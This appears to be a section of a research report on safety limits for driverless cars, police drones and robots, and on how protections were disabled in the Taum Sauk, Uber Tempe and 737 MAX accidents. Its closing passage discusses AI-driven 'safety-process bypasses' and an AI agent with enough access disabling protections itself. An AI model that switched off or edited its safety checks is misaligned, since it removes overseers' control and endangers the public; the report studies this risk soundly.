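Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. Its cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then made another change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. On 9 November, three cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones.

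The dates are not entirely clear. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) cites a state spokesperson who said three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 on 5 November, before the change. Either there were two such groups or one of the dates is wrong. The filing's date matters more because it means the change did not prevent the next entries. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 cases.

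Around the same time, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to overtake a police traffic break and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or a crash ahead. No sign or cone marks a traffic break, and the closure moves along the road, so a map of closed lanes would not have helped.

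The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its other markets. The ban was the company's second halt of the year on California freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

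The freeway ban is crude but dependable, because a car that never enters a freeway does not need to recognise a closed lane on one. The only equivalent on city streets would be to withdraw the service.

The hand-signal recall concerns the opposite error to the one in Austin. According to the official notice, as summarised in Jiemian's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a car running software older than the update of 17 September 2026 might stop for an officer but not stay stopped. The recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally assume the officer was still there.

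Austin police had noticed the general problem much earlier. A lieutenant told the council that since July 2023 the cars had struggled with people directing traffic and had followed traffic signals more than officers' directions. This may explain why the cars at Guadalupe did not respond when waved at for several minutes. The weakness police saw in 2023 was still the subject of a recall more than three years later.

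### Whether a car has a safe state at all

The case for stopping remains fairly strong. An emergency scene may have injured people on the ground, hoses across the road and firefighters stepping out from behind vehicles. A car that does not recognize what is happening will probably do less damage by stopping than by driving on. The known blockages lasted minutes, and no official has linked any of them to a death.

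The harm from a blockage depends on where the car stands, how long it stays, and whether anyone needs to get past. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* defines the fallback for a driverless car, the "minimal risk condition", as "a stable and stopped condition". A car stopped across Nueces Street would meet that description, as would one parked at the kerb, because the description includes none of these factors.

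A better fallback would be for the car to stop where it does not block the road, such as at the kerb or in a side street. As in the Simplex architecture, the fallback has to begin while recovery is still possible. A car that detects flashing lights two blocks away can turn off or park. Once it is halfway through a three-point turn in a narrow street with engines arriving, every available action may be bad. Because the car has to detect the scene early enough to stay out, this fallback depends on the same perception that NHTSA found inadequate.

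In both Austin and Dallas, a person behind the wheel eventually cleared the street. The manual override is an important safeguard, and Jay Blazek Crossley of the Texas nonprofit Farm & City told The Texas Tribune that it did not exist four years earlier. But it occupies an officer during an emergency and moves only one car at a time. If five cars were queued and each took a minute and a half, a single officer would need seven and a half minutes.

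### Geofences and response deadlines

Officials can tell the company where its cars may not go, rather than rely on the cars' perception. California adopted rules for this in April 2026, along with the safety case requirement described earlier. The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

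The main instrument is an electronic geofencing directive. A local emergency official marks an area and sends it to the company, which must direct its cars out. CDLLife describes the result as a temporary "do not enter" or "restricted area" zone. Accounts differ on what must happen within the two-minute deadline. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes it as the time allowed for clearing vehicles from the zone, while *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* describes it as the time allowed for directing the fleet to leave. Under the second account, a company could meet the deadline even if a car is boxed in and cannot obey the instruction.

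Such an order might have helped in Austin. Companies there were expected to put a geofence of roughly 1,000 feet around a major emergency, but on the night of the shooting the fence came late and was much smaller. The ambulance met the first car about eight minutes after the emergency call. An official could have kept Nueces Street clear by issuing an order within six minutes of the call, provided the fence covered the street and all cars left within two minutes of the order.

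The first crew arrived within 57 seconds, too soon for any order to have helped it. In the first minutes, dispatchers are busy sending help and may not know exactly where the emergency is or how large it will become. Automatically fencing off the area around every serious call would be faster, but it would also close many streets for calls that turn out to be minor.

The size of a geofence also limits its usefulness. At 25 miles an hour, a car on a clear road covers 1,000 feet in 27 seconds, so two minutes is ample time to leave. But an ambulance coming from a mile away travels more than four-fifths of its route outside the 1,000-foot radius, where driverless cars are still driving. A larger geofence protects more of the route but displaces more cars, which may then queue at its edge. Geofences also work poorly for emergencies that move, such as a traffic break.

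California requires companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV. They must also provide a two-way communication link and access to the manual override. A fast answer would shorten the wait at the start of a case like the one in Dallas, but most of the delay there may not have come from an unanswered call. The assistant was already talking to the constable when the system problem and the request for a badge number delayed him. A deadline for releasing the car to an officer would address such delays more directly.

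If a company's cars repeatedly cause problems, the DMV can restrict its fleet, and police can cite the company for moving violations. In Austin, Waymo paid each of the school district's tickets on time, but its cars kept illegally passing school buses, which suggests that citations alone have little effect on a fleet.

Texas relies more on approval in advance. A 2017 law stops cities from regulating driverless vehicles, so Austin could not make its 1,000-foot geofence a legal duty. According to San Saba News' *Texas begins enforcement of commercial automated vehicle requirements* (2026), commercial operators have needed state authorisation since 28 May 2026, the week of the Dallas explosion. They must certify that their vehicles can obey traffic laws and can reach the minimal risk condition if the driving system fails, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The state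 can suspend or revoke an authorisation, and the public can report serious safety concerns.

TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) states that each operator must file a plan for how first responders should interact with its vehicles. A plan that explains how to unlock the controls, for example, can save time if crews have learned it. But it does not let a dispatcher order cars out of a street, and a car certified as able to stop can still block an ambulance behind it.

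### Crash data and the missing denominator

Waymo generally responds to criticism by saying that its cars prevent crashes. It says they have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. When Waymo announced the school bus recall, its chief safety officer put injury crashes involving pedestrians at a twelfth of the human level, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Local figures also show few crashes involving self-driving cars. Travis County, which includes Austin, recorded 15,872 crashes in 2024. The city counted two that year involving a self-driving car, and The Texas Tribune found fewer than two dozen in federal data.

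The local numbers are hard to interpret without the distance driven, because there were far fewer driverless cars than ordinary ones. Waymo's own comparisons with human drivers are more informative, and if they are right, the benefit is large. Fewer serious crashes also mean fewer ambulance calls. A city could reasonably accept an occasional blocked street in exchange. But the crash figures used to justify that exchange leave out the harm caused when a car stops in front of an ambulance, because no crash occurs.

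Austin keeps a public count of problems with driverless cars. By the council's meeting in April 2026, it had reached 248 reports since 2023. The count combines collisions and near misses with stalled cars and failures to follow police directions. People submit the reports voluntarily, and the city does not verify them. California requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if they are serious. That should produce better counts, but they will still cover only the occasions when something went wrong.

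The missing figure is the number of emergency scenes the cars encountered. Suppose a fleet obstructed crews 20 times in a year. If its cars had come near 200 active scenes, they would have obstructed crews at one in ten, which no city should accept. If they had come near 200,000, the rate would be one in 10,000, which is possibly better than human drivers manage. NHTSA's "clear pattern" and Waymo's crash record are both compatible with either rate.

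The data needed to work this out already exist. Emergency dispatch systems log the time and location of each call, and companies know where their cars were. Matching the two sets of records would show each time a car came within, say, 1,000 feet of an active scene. An independent reviewer could then use the car's recordings to determine whether it entered the scene or blocked a crew, and for how long. Waymo found the earliest known case of the school bus fault through its own monitoring, without a citation. It also gave Austin a detailed account of the March shooting, but that account is confidential.

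By the rule for clean test records, 3,000 encounters without an obstruction would support an obstruction rate below one in 1,000. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars met one active scene a month, the fleet would reach 3,000 encounters in about three weeks. Reviewers would need to count cars that met the same scene as one encounter and restart the count after a major update.

It is harder to compare driverless vehicles with human drivers, because nobody records how often human drivers block an ambulance. Cameras on ambulances and fire engines could provide a sample, using the same definition of an obstruction for both. Cities should also record when an official issued each geofence order and when the last driverless car left the area, which would show whether the two-minute deadline works on a crowded street late at night.

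## Police and fire drones and robots, and whether limits can be stated in advance

A driverless car in difficulty can try to pull over, but a drone stays above people's heads until it finds somewhere to land. Its makers therefore have to decide in advance what it does when something goes wrong, and they have done so for simple faults such as a low battery. It is much less clear whether anyone can write down all the safe limits before an emergency begins. Interlocks and runtime checks can enforce only stated limits. Where nobody can state a limit, safety depends on judgement at the scene, by either a person or the AI.

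### From an emergency call to a drone overhead

Police departments call the practice of sending a drone ahead of officers "drone as first responder". The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) tried it for 13 months and set up a permanent unit in August 2026, according to its *Drone as First Responder*. Jany's *LAPD* describes a fleet of nine drones, due to grow to 24, with launch docks in five police divisions.

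Most flights follow the same course, though details vary between departments. After a call about a break-in or an armed person, a pilot at a desk decides to send a drone. The dock opens and the drone takes off by itself. Software flies it to the address, holds it steady in the wind and steers it around obstacles. On arrival, the pilot points the camera and tells the drone where to hover. The software can also act unprompted, for example by turning the drone back when the battery runs low. People therefore decide whether to launch, what to look at and what to tell the officers on their way, and the software mostly controls how the drone flies.

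The main benefit is speed. LAPD officials say the drones reach the scene before officers about half the time, and that in roughly a tenth of cases the pictures let police cancel other units. Skydio's *Los Angeles Police Department's DFR pilot program delivers strong results*, a page from a drone manufacturer, reports that drones arrived first on 73 percent of dispatched calls. The two figures may count different things, since the LAPD also flies drones at the request of officers, who may already be at the scene.

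### What each built-in limit measures

Six limits are common on drones of this kind:

| Limit | What it measures | What the drone does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height cap | Air pressure compared with the launch point, or satellite position | Stops climbing | The ground falls away, so the drone is higher above the street than its reading shows |
| Geofence | Satellite position compared with a stored map | Stops or turns back | Tall buildings reflect the satellite signals, or the map is out of date |
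| Obstacle sensing | Distance to nearby surfaces, often from cameras | Brakes or steers around | Darkness, glass, thin wires |
| Return on lost link | Time since the last signal from the pilot | Flies home along a preset route | Home has moved, or something new stands in the way |
| Low-battery landing | Charge left compared with charge needed to get home | Returns, or lands where it is | A headwind makes the trip longer than estimated |
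| Parachute | A sudden fall or tilt | Cuts the motors and opens a canopy | The drone is too low for the canopy to open |

Engineers can express each of these limits as a number, but the right number often depends on conditions. Skydio gives a top speed of 42 miles an hour, or 19 metres a second, for the LAPD's drones. At that speed, a drone that takes half a second to react and brakes at five metres per second squared needs about 45 metres to stop. If its cameras can detect a wall only 20 metres away at night, it should fly no faster than about 26 miles an hour.

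Wind has a similar effect on the battery limit. At top speed, a drone two miles from its dock needs just under three minutes to get home in still air, but five and a half against a 20-mile-an-hour headwind. Software can estimate the wind and keep more charge in reserve, but the wind may strengthen after the drone has set out.

A parachute greatly reduces the energy of a falling drone's impact if it opens in time. Ignoring air resistance, a two-kilogram drone that falls from 200 feet (61 metres) hits the ground with about 1,200 joules of energy. Under a canopy that slows it to five metres a second, it hits with 25 joules. But if the system takes a second and a half to detect the fall and open the canopy, the drone first drops 11 metres, so the parachute would not open in time for a drone hovering outside a second-floor window.

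### Crashes in Los Angeles and New York

According to Jany, the LAPD's annual report includes two drone crashes in November 2025. On the night the Dodgers won the World Series, a drone helping with crowd control lost its connection because so many people nearby were using their phones. It crashed onto a sidewalk, and a bystander threw it in a bin. Four days later, another drone hit a high-rise in the dark.

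Losing the link should not have brought the first drone down, since the usual fallback is to fly home. Either that fallback did not work or something else failed as well, and Jany does not say which. The cause of the lost link is more worrying, because the drone could have fallen on the same crowd that overloaded the network. This fault is therefore most likely where it would do most harm. The same problem arose earlier with the chlorine analyser, which gave a dosing model wrong readings and disabled its interlock at the same time.

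In New York, a police drone fell and caught fire near a fan zone during the 2026 World Cup, according to the Brooklyn Eagle. The police reported a malfunction. Skydio said the flight logs contained no evidence of a safety malfunction that could have caused the crash, and investigators had not determined the cause. After an earlier fire, in May 2025, Skydio found a worn battery connector and began monitoring its drones' data for signs of the same wear. Of the six limits in the table, only the parachute helps when a drone suddenly loses power.

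No injuries were reported in these four cases. The LA Local (2026) reports that the LAPD made 3,030 flights in support of calls and 480 for high-risk operations from June to December 2025. If the annual report lists every crash, the two crashes amount to one in about 1,750 flights. Two crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be as high as one in 560. The department made at least 39 flights on 15 April 2026. At that pace, one crash per 1,750 flights would mean about eight crashes a year.

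### What the aviation authority requires

American pilots must normally see and avoid other aircraft from inside their own. Drone pilots cannot do this, so police and fire departments need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly drones. Unmanned Aerial Online (2026) reports that the agency has cleared more than 1,000 departments through a faster process since April 2025. The waiver's conditions are in the FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025).

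About 87 percent of applicants accept a basic cap of 200 feet above the ground, where buildings and trees keep most other aircraft away. Outside controlled airspace, they may fly up to 100 feet above the top of a tall obstacle when next to it, but never above 400 feet. The rest have radar or other equipment that detects aircraft, which lets them fly at 400 feet in the open. Every drone needs a flashing light, and those under the 200-foot version also need a receiver for the position signals that many aircraft broadcast. Visibility must be at least three miles, and the drone must stay 500 feet below any cloud. The waiver sets no maximum distance from the pilot.

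The height cap works less well at emergencies than elsewhere, because air ambulances and police helicopters descend to the same scenes. In July 2026 a drone struck an LAPD helicopter while crews fought a brush fire, according to Police1's *Drone crashes into LAPD helicopter as first responders fight brush fire* (2026). The helicopter had minor damage and had to land, but no one was injured. A police drone at the same fire would have posed the same hazard, regardless of who was flying the drone that struck the helicopter.

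The rule for flying over people is different because the FAA lets the department decide whether a call is a "life-safety emergency." If it is, the department may fly a drone over people without a parachute. On any other call, a drone weighing more than 0.88 pounds needs a parachute unless its model meets the FAA's separate standards for flight over people or the FAA gives special approval. The FAA warns that many calls are not life-safety emergencies and that flights over open-air crowds typically do not qualify. The department may have little more than a caller's description to go on when it decides.

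Departments can also ask for different limits during an emergency. FAA's *Emergency Situations* gives a telephone number for urgent requests, and says that emergency approval to fly a drone beyond the operator's sight will typically require a temporary restriction on other flights in the area. This is a reasonable way to deal with the difficulty of setting limits in advance, because an official can judge the actual case. But the request takes time, and Zoldi reports in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* that too many departments learn the procedure only after a disaster.

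The FAA has not yet finished Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. It published a proposal in August 2025, and the law gives it until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. On 3 December the text was still under White House review, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The main dispute is over right of way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones, except near airports and heliports, in the busiest airspace and over the most densely populated areas. This would replace a pilot's judgement with a rule that software can follow. But pilots can't give way to a small drone they haven't seen, and the FAA reopened comments on the point in January.

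### Aircraft that put out fires

Firefighting aircraft need further limits because they drop things. In April 2025 the helicopter maker Sikorsky and the company Rain flew an autonomous Black Hawk over live test fires in California. AIN (2025) reports that gusts reached 30 knots and that safety pilots were on board. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and CAL FIRE Join Forces to Enhance Autonomous Aerial Firefighting Technologies* (2025) announced a five-year programme with California's state fire agency in September 2025. The flights showed that the helicopter could fight fires that local crews had prepared, but a demonstration doesn't establish how often it would fail.

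A competition in Alaska in June 2026 was a harder test. Each team had to watch 1,000 square kilometres for eight hours. When organisers lit a fire, the team's machines had ten minutes to find it and put it out without human intervention, while ignoring decoys such as a campfire or a barbecue. Mouallem reports in *How to win an XPRIZE* that the defence company Anduril missed its first two fires and chose to try a third. Anduril later received $2.2 million, but nobody won the grand prize. Dryad Networks (2026), a German competitor, announced that its system had detected and suppressed fires autonomously.

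XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) describes the teams' methods but gives no scores. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of reliability, because a system that succeeds 37 percent of the time would still put out three fires in a row about one time in 20.

All three teams designed their systems to confirm a fire before dropping anything on it. In Dryad's system, gas sensors raise the alarm, one drone checks the spot with an infrared camera, and another carries the water. Confirming the fire makes a mistaken drop less likely but uses up some of the ten minutes, and XPRIZE notes that a drone can extinguish a fire only in its earliest stage. The organisers chose a remote site partly to reduce hazards on the ground, so the tests give little evidence about fires near residents or firefighters, whom a drop could hurt.

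### Limits that do not reduce to a number

The rules in this table run from one that a simple device can enforce to one that rests almost entirely on judgement:

| Rule | What a machine can measure | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below 200 feet | Height | Very little |
| Use a parachute over people, except in a life-safety emergency | Weight, presence of people | Whether a life is at risk |
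| Keep clear of a panicking crowd | Distance, crowd density | Whether people are frightened and where they will run |
| Do not pin an injured person | Force of contact | How much force the injury can bear |
| Use deadly force only as a last resort | Very little | Whether any other option remains |

Sometimes a limit is hard to set in advance because no sensor detects the thing that matters. Crowd safety specialists worry when density reaches about five people per square metre, which an overhead camera can estimate. NYPD (2026) already lists monitoring congestion at large events among the uses of New York's police drones. But a crowd may start to run at a much lower density, perhaps because a drone has swooped towards it. The density then becomes dangerous only when people reach a barrier, which is too late for the drone to prevent the danger by keeping away.

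Contact force is easy to measure, but the safe amount depends on the person. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people, limits steady force on the chest to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. That limit is meant for healthy adult workers. Half that force could seriously harm someone with broken ribs, and a rescue robot has no way to check for them before making contact.

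In other cases the acceptable risk depends on what is at stake. Flying a two-kilogram drone over a queue of people is reasonable if a gunman is approaching them, but not if someone has reported a stolen bicycle. Even with better sensors, somebody would still have to decide how much danger to bystanders a given benefit justifies. FAA official John Meehan told a conference in March 2026 that departments regularly "transfer the risk" from officers to bystanders while asking for waivers in the name of safety, Zoldi reports.

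An AI model could learn to recognise panic or injury from examples, without a written definition. Developers would then need evidence that it does so reliably, and would again face the difficulties of making a safety case. The model would also have to act on what it recognised. In Alt's robot tests, most unsafe actions came after the model had pointed out the danger.

### Police robots and deadly force

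In 2016 police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot to carry an explosive to a gunman who had killed five officers, and the explosion killed him. A person controlled the robot throughout. The case raised the question of whether a department could write a rule for using a robot this way again.

San Francisco tried to set limits in advance in 2022, after a California law required police to obtain approval for written policies on military equipment. The draft policy allowed a robot to use deadly force only if someone's life was in imminent danger and no other option was adequate. The city's supervisors added that officers must first have tried or ruled out alternatives, and that only a few senior officers could give permission. They approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November. A week later, after public protest, they reversed the decision, barred deadly force by robots for the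 time being and sent the question back to a committee.

Supporters had argued that a robot could end a mass shooting without exposing another officer to gunfire. Opponents feared that distance would make killing easier and that police would stretch the exception. The text could not settle the dispute because the officer in charge decides what terms such as "imminent" mean, so the real safeguard was that officer's seniority. An AI system given the same text would lack that safeguard unless a person still had to approve the action.

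A 2023 Illinois law let police use drones at more kinds of public events but banned weapons on them, lethal or not. The ban is relatively easy to check because an inspector can look at the drone. Since 2018, federal law has also barred drones from carrying dangerous weapons without the FAA's permission.

Equipment bans also have gaps. Some models in the New York police fleet can break windows, according to Brooklyn Eagle. A glass breaker is a tool, but it can injure someone behind the window as badly as some weapons.

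### Cautious limits and what they cost

Supporters of fixed limits can reasonably reply that nobody needs to define a panicking crowd if drones stay away from every crowd. A drone that loses power at 200 feet while flying at 42 miles an hour travels at most about 66 metres horizontally before it hits the ground, ignoring wind. A rule to stay at least 70 metres from any group of more than, say, 20 people would therefore protect nearly everyone in it. The software would have to count people, which is much easier than judging whether they are frightened.

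Some limits reduce a drone's usefulness more than others. Staying 70 metres to one side may make no difference in an open square, where a zoom camera still gives a clear view. In a narrow street, buildings may hide an injured person whom a drone directly overhead would have found. Fitting parachutes costs money and shortens flights somewhat, and the FAA advises departments to consider it if they plan to send a drone to every call. The weather limits are more restrictive. A drone that must stay 500 feet below cloud can't fly at 200 feet when the cloud base is lower than 700 feet, so a department may have no drone on a foggy night when a child is missing. Skydio credits two LAPD drones with helping to find a missing five-year-old in less than five minutes.

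As a rough estimate from the Los Angeles figures, a cautious rule that cancelled 500 of every 10,000 flights would prevent about 0.3 crashes at the average crash rate. Police would lose about 250 early views of a scene and about 50 chances to release units for other calls, which looks like a poor trade. A rule that targeted the riskiest flights would prevent more crashes than this. One of the two Los Angeles crashes happened at a crowd, where a 70-metre rule might have kept the drone clear of people. The other happened at night, and a ban on night flights would remove far more than 5 percent of the benefit.

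Caution also depends on one option being clearly safer, and in some emergencies none is. A robot in a burning building might hurt an injured man by dragging him, but leaving him in the smoke could kill him. Not touching him is no safer than moving him, just as stopping was no safer than driving on for some of the cars in the previous section. For such cases, a department can write down in advance who decides and what they should consider, but probably not what they should decide.

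### How to find out which limits can be written

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether limits can be stated in advance. They could show experienced police and fire commanders video from past incidents, stop it at several points, and ask each commander separately where a drone or robot should not go. If the commanders mostly agree, engineers could write their shared judgment as a rule, using half of the recordings, and test it on the other half. If the commanders disagree, a written rule would only hide a choice between their answers, and the city should make that choice openly or leave it to a named person.

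Cities also need to know how much the limits delay information to crews. For every flight that a limit cancels, diverts or cuts short, a department could log the limit and how much later the first useful information reached the crew. The LAPD's published figures show how often drones arrive first but not by how many minutes, so they can't be used to estimate these delays.

Accident records also need to improve. The FAA's waiver requires departments to report incidents but does not routinely require them to report how many flights they make. If 1,000 departments each flew 300 times a year and published both figures, a year without a serious injury would be evidence that serious injuries occur in fewer than one in 100,000 flights. Departments should report flights over crowds and flights at night separately, because a low average rate could hide a high risk in either.

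## Whether protections stay independent and switched on

Even a precisely defined safety limit gives no protection if someone has moved the device that enforces it, switched it off, or made it depend on the same faulty sensor as the controls. Official investigations of three accidents show how this happens. Only one, the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, involved AI. The Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner used conventional automation, but protections could fail in the same ways in a plant or vehicle controlled by AI.

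### Taum Sauk: backup probes higher than the wall

The Taum Sauk power station pumped water up to a mountaintop reservoir when demand for electricity was low and let it run back down through turbines when demand was high. The reservoir had no spillway, so water pumped in after it was full would go over the wall. Nobody was on site at night, according to the Southeast Missourian, and operators at another dam ran the pumps remotely.

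*Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an independent panel's report for the federal energy regulator, traces the reservoir's collapse to autumn 2004, when the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir to stop leaks and replaced its level instruments. The new main system used pressure sensors deep in the water, which measure the level from the weight of the water above them. To avoid piercing the liner, the installers did not bolt the sensors' pipes to the concrete. Currents from the pumps then pushed the pipes out of line and pulled the sensors upwards, so they had less water above them and read low.

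The backup used two probes hung inside the wall near the top. Water touching them completed an electrical circuit that could stop the pumps. A broken pressure sensor could not affect the probes. But parts of the wall had settled by one to two feet since 1963, and the people who set the probes apparently did not realise that 33 of the wall's panels were lower than the upper probe.

| | Elevation in feet | Compared with the wall's lowest point |
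|---|---|---|
| Level displayed when the last pump stopped | 1,593.7 | 3.3 below |
| Automatic stop for the last pump | 1,594.0 | 3.0 below |
| Backup probes as first installed | 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 | 1.0 and 0.8 below |
| Lowest point of the wall | 1,597.0 | |
| Backup probes as found afterwards | About 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 | 0.4 and 0.7 above |
| Highest actual water level, as estimated | About 1,597.7 | 0.7 above |

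Staff had warnings that the display was wrong. On 27 September 2005 they found the water within four inches of the top of the wall, although the display showed a normal level. They excluded one sensor and added 0.4 feet to the average of the others. In October they noticed that the pipes had moved, and lowered the level at which the pumps automatically stopped by two feet. By 13 December the display was about 4.2 feet too low, judging by a separate pressure gauge in the power station. Staff had also discussed lowering the backup probes, but one employee recalled in an email that they had chosen the height so that ordinary waves would not stop the pumps.

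On 14 December one pump stopped automatically at 4:39 a.m. An operator stopped the other at 5:15, just before it would have stopped automatically, but water was already pouring over the wall. The water washed away the rock embankment underneath, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes through a gap 720 feet wide. More than a billion gallons ran down the mountain, knocking a house off its foundation and injuring three children, ENR reported. The company paid $40 million for the clean-up, according to the Southeast Missourian, and a $15 million federal fine.

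Investigators tested the probes and their relays in clear and muddy water, at different temperatures and with ice, and they worked every time. A calculation from the failure rates of their parts would therefore have shown a reliable backup. Finding the problem required measuring the probes' actual heights, because the drawings put them at 1,596.7 and 1,596.9 feet, just below the lowest point of the wall.

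Two software changes had weakened the backup further. In December 2004 engineers changed the logic so that both probes had to be wet for a minute to trigger the backup, whereas either had been enough before. If each probe independently fails one time in 100, this change raises the chance that the backup fails from one in 10,000 to about one in 50. The change may also have affected the accident. By some estimates the water reached the lower probe, which under the old logic could have stopped the pump a few minutes sooner, although the wall would already have been overflowing. In September 2005 a programming error disconnected one pump from the backup. The error went unnoticed for three months but played no part in the accident.

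Commercial pressure added to the danger. Every extra foot of water meant more electricity to sell, and the plant's superintendent told police that he felt pressure from his bosses after lowering the level, the Southeast Missourian reports. Water Power Magazine quotes staff of the state's utility commission, who called the collapse "entirely avoidable" because the company had known for over two months that the sensors were unreliable. Hendron and colleagues also blame the design, because a spillway big enough for both pumps would have carried the water away safely without relying on sensors or their settings.

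### Tempe: emergency braking switched off while the computer drove

Uber was testing a driverless system in a modified Volvo when the car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. An operator sat behind the wheel but was looking down at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

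| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | By turns an unknown object and a vehicle, not in its path | The car continued |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in its path | The car continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in its path | The software planned to steer around her |
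| 1.2 | A bicycle, in its path | A one-second delay before braking began |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, in its path | An alert sounded, and the software planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

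Uber had added the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard or the operator could take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision completely, not if it would only make the impact less severe.

When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which by a rough calculation would have stopped it in about 21 metres. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to engage, the car would still have hit her, but at around 14 mph instead of 39. Removing the delay alone would not have achieved this, because braking that hard exceeded the limit Uber had set for its software.

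Volvo had fitted the car with separate collision warning and emergency braking systems that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but these switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving. According to the two companies, the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and was assessing its own product, so the real system might have done worse. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also found that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had "removed a layer of safety redundancy". After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict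 between the systems and made Volvo's available while its own computer was driving.

Winther and Fredriksen argue that AI can handle the driving if a separate function prevents collisions. The Volvo left the factory with such a function, but the AI's developers disabled it because it did not work well with their system.

### The 737 MAX: more authority, one sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both involved MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS followed fixed rules and contained no AI.

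Boeing made the system more powerful during development. In 2012, Boeing described it to regulators in two lines of a 482-slide presentation as a minor modification that worked only at higher speeds, according to Insurance Journal (2020). In 2016, Boeing extended it to a wide range of speeds. The movement it could command rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to Indonesia's final accident report, as described in a newspaper article reproduced in *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*.

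The US transport department's inspector general found that Boeing had submitted no certification documents to the FAA about the change to MCAS, AIN (2020) reported. The FAA's flight test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of international regulators, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed and had not evaluated it as a complete function. The inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process's limitations led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

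MCAS could move the tail more than 2.5 degrees by activating repeatedly. The FAA (2020) explains that if the false reading continued, the system reset each time a pilot used the electric trim switch, and MCAS moved the tail again five seconds after the pilot released it. Each movement was a fixed amount, wherever the tail already was. If the pilot corrected only part of each movement, the rest accumulated. Two full movements without correction would total 5 degrees, more than eight times the original 0.6.

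A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, because the system relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of the oncoming air. On the aircraft that crashed in Indonesia, a repair had left the replacement sensor miscalibrated. The Anchorage Daily News (2019) reports that the error was 21 degrees and had also triggered MCAS on the previous day's flight. A message meant to warn pilots that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

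Boeing's changes addressed each of these weaknesses. MCAS now compares both sensors, moves the tail once per event, and stops at a point that leaves the pilots enough control.

### Which of these failures AI makes likelier

AI seems most likely to increase the pressure to disable protections that interfere with normal running. A learned controller may cause more needless stops by giving commands that the designers of an old protection did not expect. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI can also raise false alarms that cause downtime and distract operators. Each needless stop gives busy staff a reason to raise a limit or add a delay, as at Taum Sauk and Uber. In their December 2025 guidance, the agencies list "safety-process bypasses" among the significant risks of adding AI to plants, and warn that intruders could manipulate AI software to get around safety measures. These are expert judgements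 about risk and don't show how often bypasses happen.

An AI agent with enough access could also disable a protection itself. The persistent agent in Joo and Kim's trial did no damage because it could not alter the layer that refused its commands. The trial therefore didn't test whether the agent would leave those limits alone if it could edit them. Vyas and Mercangöz likewise gave their models no way to bypass the simulated plant's safety functions, so their results don't show whether the models would have tried.

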